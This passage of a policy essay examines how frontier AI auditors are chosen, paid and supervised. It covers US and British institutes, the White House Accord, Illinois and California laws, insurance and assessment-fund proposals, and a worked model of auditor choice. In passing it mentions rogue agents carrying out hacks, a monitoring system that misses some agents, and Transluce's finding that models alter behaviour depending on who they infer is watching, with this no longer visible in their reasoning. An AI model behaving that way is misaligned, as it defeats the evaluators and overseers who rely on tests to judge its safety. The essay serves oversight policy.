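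The supporters have a point, because CAISI had little influence where it was. It had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government blocked them for nearly three weeks in June, but Transformer found that the results hardly affected the decision. Staff who work beside the president's advisers may be heard more easily, but they will find it harder to publish anything those advisers dislike. Informal reporting also leaves no clear record of who asked for what.

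In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, though its sponsor hoped for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A legal duty to publish, like the PCAOB's, would probably do more for CAISI's independence than protecting its director from dismissal.

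### The dispute over evaluators' beliefs

The administration distrusted private evaluators as well. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these ties once threatened to make outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

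Part of the concern has merit, because evaluators who expect a catastrophe may choose tests designed to find one and read ambiguous behaviour as a warning. Their donors may add to the bias. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation has funded a great deal of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn.

The evaluators' best answer to the charge that they invent danger is their published work, which others can check and which has not always been alarming. In 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk of the kinds it had examined. It also ran a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, a result that would not help anyone trying to show that AI was about to become uncontrollable. The published work is a weaker answer to the charge that evaluators look for only some dangers, because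 an organisation can report honestly on loss of control and never study fraud. Evaluators could address that by inviting sceptics to help choose the tests and by stating beforehand which results would count as reassuring.

The methods for testing AI are immature, though "pseudoscience" is too strong a word for them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Tests that check only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. These weaknesses are a reason to improve outside assessments. As a technology investor, Sacks had his own interest in avoiding such assessments.

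Trump endorsed outside auditors on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord. Rogue OpenAI agents had carried out several high-profile hacks, an election was approaching, and Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. The evaluators' beliefs and donors had not changed. Trump's support arose from these outside circumstances, so he could withdraw it if they changed.

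### Does public money make a tester independent?

A publicly funded institute does not need fees from the companies it tests, but politicians control its budget and its director's job, and they may want a particular finding. A government can defund its own institute much more easily than the United States could defund WADA, which has other funders.

Some commercial dependence also remains. An institute without legal powers needs developers' goodwill, and governments want those companies to invest. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that Britain's autumn budget promised money for both AI growth and AI security. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access. The gift does not go to AISI, but it comes from companies that AISI tests. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, had asked for more AISI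 funding, and OpenAI lobbied for CAISI. Companies may want a credible tester because its approval is valuable, or a friendly one because it might help them avoid stricter regulation.

AISI currently looks more independent than CAISI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director, which could in time make the institute more secretive. There is no public sign that ministers have blocked its findings, but no statute would stop them, so its independence depends largely on their restraint.

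### Can institutes check each other?

A minister who can silence one institute has no authority over another country's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two institutes would stay silent about a dangerous finding 40% of the time. If their reasons were unrelated, both would stay silent in only

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of cases. If the same developer refused access to both, or both governments wanted the same company's investment, the figure could be close to 40%.

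The US and British institutes have an agreement to share research and model testing, and they published a joint test of Claude in 2024. The vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable suggest that a second institute is useful even when the first has stopped publishing. But the most capable Western models belong to American companies. The US government restricted Mythos and Fable through export controls, and it could use the same power to keep a model from British testers. A developer could also decline to renew AISI's access.

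Downloadable models are the exception. AISI or a Chinese institute could repeat CAISI's work on DeepSeek now. International checks are therefore easiest for models like DeepSeek's and hardest for the unreleased American systems that worry evaluators most.

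## Rules for choosing, paying and supervising AI auditors

The Trump administration and several states began writing rules for private AI auditors while the administration was restricting what CAISI could publish. Six technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire one. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California has passed two laws on who counts as a qualified auditor. All of these arrangements let developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

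### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its single page of text calls for four layers of control, which National Law Review summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
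2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord imposes no legal duty or penalty, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories left open turning the four steps into law later.

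CNA (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before that review. Transluce is spending six weeks at OpenAI on a much narrower task, so the first board reviews will probably rely mostly on what the companies' own staff report.

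The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how the auditor should test, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. It also has no rules on payment, though the word "hire" in the December statement suggests that developers will usually pay. The board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the Accord doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor, which audit committees at American public companies have had since 2002. A chief executive could therefore pick the auditor who reports to the committee.

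Some critics of these gaps are auditors, who have a commercial interest in how the government fills them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if accreditation became a requirement. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Still, nothing in the Accord's text prevents a case Desai describes, in which a developer hires a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and customers mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

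### What the laws require

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which contains the requirement, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

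According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers that break the law face civil penalties, though private citizens cannot sue under it. Among other things, the auditor checks a safety framework that the developer wrote, much as Formula One's engine makers once wrote their own measuring procedures. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to comply.

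California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The law does not require any audits. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment from the developers they assess at reasonable market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. They must be independent of the developer in their operations and management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports.

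The ban on fees tied to results addresses the crudest form of pressure, but auditors still have an unwritten incentive to please clients so they can keep them next year. The threat of losing the state's designation does more to counter that incentive, because it gives auditors more to lose if someone exposes a false pass.

Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is also relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, but it does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version went much further by presuming that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model, unless the victim could prove otherwise. Legislators were wise to drop that presumption while developers choose their certifiers, because it would have made a lenient certificate more valuable.

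California's other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Registered auditors must give the company they audit a signed report. According to CalMatters, they may not take on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity, and they may not seek a job with the company during the audit. They could apparently apply for one the day after finishing, whereas American financial auditors must wait a year before taking a client's top finance jobs. An earlier version, described in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would also have required auditors to explain how the company could comply. That would have been useful to the company, but auditors might later have had to assess their own advice.

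Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the California bills, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

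Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the safety duties in the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code specifies when developers need independent assessments. Broadly, a developer that signs the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks. The developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical in a field with few evaluators, but it rewards developers for searching half-heartedly.

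| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit? | No | Yes, yearly for large developers | No | No, it regulates auditors | For signatories, with exceptions |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer chooses; payment left open | Developer retains the auditor | Developer chooses and may pay market rates | Audited company engages the auditor | Developer chooses |
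| Independence | Undefined | Independent third party | No operational or management dependence; no fee tied to the result | No conflicting interest; no job-seeking during the audit | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
| Who sees the results | Board committee | Act sets publication rules, with some exemptions from public-records requests | State receives yearly reports on auditors' methods and funding, not on each audit | Audited company | EU's AI Office |
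| Outside supervision | None | State emergency-management agency administers the act | State agency can remove an auditor's designation | State register | AI Office supervises developers |
| Dates | Auditor by 31 December 2026 | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, under California's usual rule | Published July 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

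Auditors' access gets the least attention. Illinois has rules on access, but neither the Accord nor SB 813 entitles an auditor to see any specific material. An auditor designated in California could meet every test of independence and still see only what the developer agrees to show.

### Assurance levels and AEF-1

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The first matches the best practice when the paper was written, when auditors relied heavily on information from the company and could draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception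 by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes the top two levels as infeasible for now.

The levels help with a dilemma that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes. If an assessor makes its best guess about a company that withholds information, the company can benefit from hiding bad facts. If the assessor gives a bad score instead, the company can dismiss the score as uninformed. Shlegeris cites AI Lab Watch, which rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. An auditor who reports a level alongside the conclusion can avoid guessing by saying that the controls looked sound but that this was only a first-level audit. Developers would have little reason to pay for a higher level unless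 customers and regulators insisted on one.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and people to observe cooling-off periods before moving between developers and auditors. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Audit findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a developer changed a model. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

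These rules are sensible, but they do not resolve the central problem of payment. The paper says only that alternatives to payment by the developer "should also be urgently explored" and discusses them in an appendix. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became normal but would also have to follow the conflict-of-interest rules. A body like the PCAOB for AI auditors would need better protection than the PCAOB itself, whose members the SEC can dismiss at will.

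The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators that use it disclose the conditions they worked under, so readers can judge how far to rely on the results. Because AEF-1 concerns working conditions, an evaluation could meet it and still use poor tests. The forum also can't force developers to accept its terms. AEF-1 may be most useful before the work starts, because an evaluator can point to a published minimum when a developer offers less. This works only if competing evaluators also refuse the developer's offer.

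### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a design called regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if it fails. The argument for this design is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and write rules too slowly, while private regulators could compete to find better methods.

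The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related idea into model legislation. Developers could opt in to receive some protection from lawsuits. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's verifiers could not impose meaningful penalties, a power that Hadfield and her co-author Jack Clark of Anthropic had given their private regulators. A Fathom verifier could only refuse certification and lose the client.

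Governments are already trying versions of the design. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets a state department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. A bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes both schemes and criticises them because developers would typically select and pay the verifiers.

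Scholl's main evidence is the market for credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalty for leniency came years later, if at all. Delay makes a penalty much weaker. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of $100 million ten years away is worth

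$100 million / 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $39 million

today, and the managers who chose leniency may have left by then.

Both designs partly address this, since a government that spotted a lenient verifier early could revoke its licence before any disaster. Competition would then reward whoever met the standard most cheaply. But lenient verifiers are hard to spot. Catastrophes, like airliner crashes, are rare, and a government that waited for them would learn too late which verifiers were careless. To catch them earlier, it would need to repeat some of their work, which requires much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

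### Insurers and a common fund

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger, so it has a reason to want an honest assessment. Insurers already do something like an audit on a small scale. Before selling a policy, they often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

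The policies are far too small for the largest developers. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Specialist insurers think the biggest companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that no one sells it.

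A legal requirement to carry insurance could enlarge the market, but insurers would still ignore harm that nobody can successfully sue over or that exceeds the policy's limit. They also have no obvious reason to publish what they find. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. That would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also remove insurers' reason to look closely at the worst risks. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as agents making costly mistakes for business customers, than to catastrophes.

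Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, which would break the link between developer and assessor more directly. Leading companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the two used in 2025, that came to

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

for the smallest contributor and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

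Five companies paying the lowest amount in that range would raise about $50 million a year, roughly three times the grant METR announced in 2024. The signatories of the Accord have already agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, so they could create such a fund without waiting for a law. But a company that joins voluntarily could leave after a harsh report, much as the United States stopped paying WADA. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be safer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, start the fund. The Forum can supply money and expertise, but its members should have no vote on who assesses them.

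### The case for letting developers choose

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes an approach that leaves more to developers, who engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors may confirm the company's own evaluations, apply different methods or supply expertise the company lacks. The report describes Forum members' practices and does not cover audits required by law.

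There are three good arguments for letting developers choose their auditors. The first is that, as the Forum says, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The skills involved also differ a great deal, so a specialist in cyberattacks may be unable to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, is quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. A developer knows which roles those are, but someone drawing auditors' names from a list may not.

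Security is another argument, because each additional outsider who can see a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or training methods could leak them. Developers also work fast, and an assigned auditor new to a company's systems could spend weeks learning them and either delay a release or finish after it.

These arguments justify keeping out unqualified or insecure auditors, but they are a much weaker reason to let the developer choose among auditors that have already passed the same checks. The Forum adds that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer chose an auditor for its skill or its leniency.

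A developer can also seek a favorable audit without changing auditors, by deciding what they examine. The Forum suggests replicating results that fall close to a danger threshold, for example when a developer reports that its model is just below the limit for autonomous AI research. This is excellent advice, because reported results can bunch just under a limit, as the Gujarat readings did. But under developer-led assessment, the company that reported the favorable result also decides whether anyone repeats the test.

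### One developer, three auditors

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model and must choose among three qualified auditors. The developer's monitoring system misses some of its AI agents. All three auditors would discover the gap, but A has a 90% chance of reporting it, B 60% and C 30%. A report would make the developer fix the gap and delay the release, at a cost of $50 million. If nobody reports it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. An insurer covers the first $50 million. All of these numbers are invented.

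Under free choice, the expected cost of delay is $45 million with A, $30 million with B and $15 million with C. A developer that thinks only about delay will choose C. The accident could change its mind, but only if it expects to bear enough of the damage. Each unreported gap would have to cost it more than the $50 million delay, so with a 10% chance of an accident it must expect to pay more than

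$50 million / 0.10 = $500 million

If its managers think the chance is only 1%, even full liability for $2 billion is not enough, because the expected cost is $20 million. Managers under pressure to release a product are likely to favour the lower estimate.

Some developers would choose A. A developer that sees only a 10% chance of a gap expects delay to cost it $3 million more with A than with C (0.10 × 0.60 × $50 million). If customers know that A is strict, a clean report from A could easily win the developer more business than that. Dopuch and Simunic made the same argument for buying a credible audit. The argument depends on customers learning who the auditor was and what it concluded, and the Accord guarantees neither.

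With random assignment, each auditor has a one-in-three chance, so the gap comes to light

(90% + 60% + 30%) / 3 = 60%

of the time. An insurer that chose the auditor would do better still. Its expected payout on an unreported gap is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, which makes its expected losses $0.5 million with A, $2 million with B and $3.5 million with C. It will therefore prefer A to B unless A charges at least $1.5 million more. Yet choosing A over B prevents $60 million of expected damage (0.30 × 0.10 × $2 billion), before counting the cost of delay. Because the policy covers one-fortieth of the damage, the insurer values strictness at one-fortieth of what it is worth.

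| | Free choice | Random assignment | Insurer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely auditor | C | A, B or C, with equal chances | A, unless it is too expensive |
| Chance that the gap comes to light | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Effect of leniency on the auditor's business | Wins clients | None | Loses the insurer's work, unless developers can switch insurers |

The last row of the table matters most in the long run. Under free choice, A and B lose work to C and may become more lenient as a result. Random assignment removes that incentive, but it does not by itself give C a reason to improve. Someone also has to check the auditors' work and drop the auditors who do it badly, as the researchers in Gujarat recognised when they combined random assignment with back-checks. Insurer choice could also get worse over time. If the developer threatens to move to an insurer that accepts C, its current insurer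 will accept C too if it would still make a profit after the extra claims.

### Dividing the choice

Dividing an audit among different people removes much of the conflict between expertise and independence. Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts, for example by trying to break into a company's systems, from analysing the evidence and judging how much risk remains. He thinks these tasks need different skills and that one organisation need not do both.

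A developer could then choose its own specialist testers, who need rare skills and deep access. A fund or regulator would assign the auditor that weighs all the evidence, drawing at random from firms that had already passed security and conflict-of-interest checks. The developer could object to a firm only for reasons that the fund or regulator would publish. These auditors would need broad expertise, but far fewer of them would need the skills to attack a model or handle its weights.

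A reviewer that relies on tests by people the developer chose could still be misled, as BRE's report misled its readers. It should therefore be able to have a tester of its own choosing repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is harder with an AI model than with a chimney. Researchers at Transluce found in August 2026 that models change their behaviour somewhat depending on who they infer is talking to them, and that this no longer shows in newer models' visible reasoning, as Krywko reports. Two honest testers may therefore get different results. The reviewer could reduce the problem by re-examining records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which it could do without the model detecting it.

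An assignment would have to last long enough for the reviewer to learn the company's systems, perhaps two or three years, but a longer stay could also bring the reviewer's staff too close to the company's employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries about auditors who enjoy the Friday drinks. Random assignment doesn't prevent these friendships, so the reviewer's staff would do better to work mainly from their own offices and visit when they need to.
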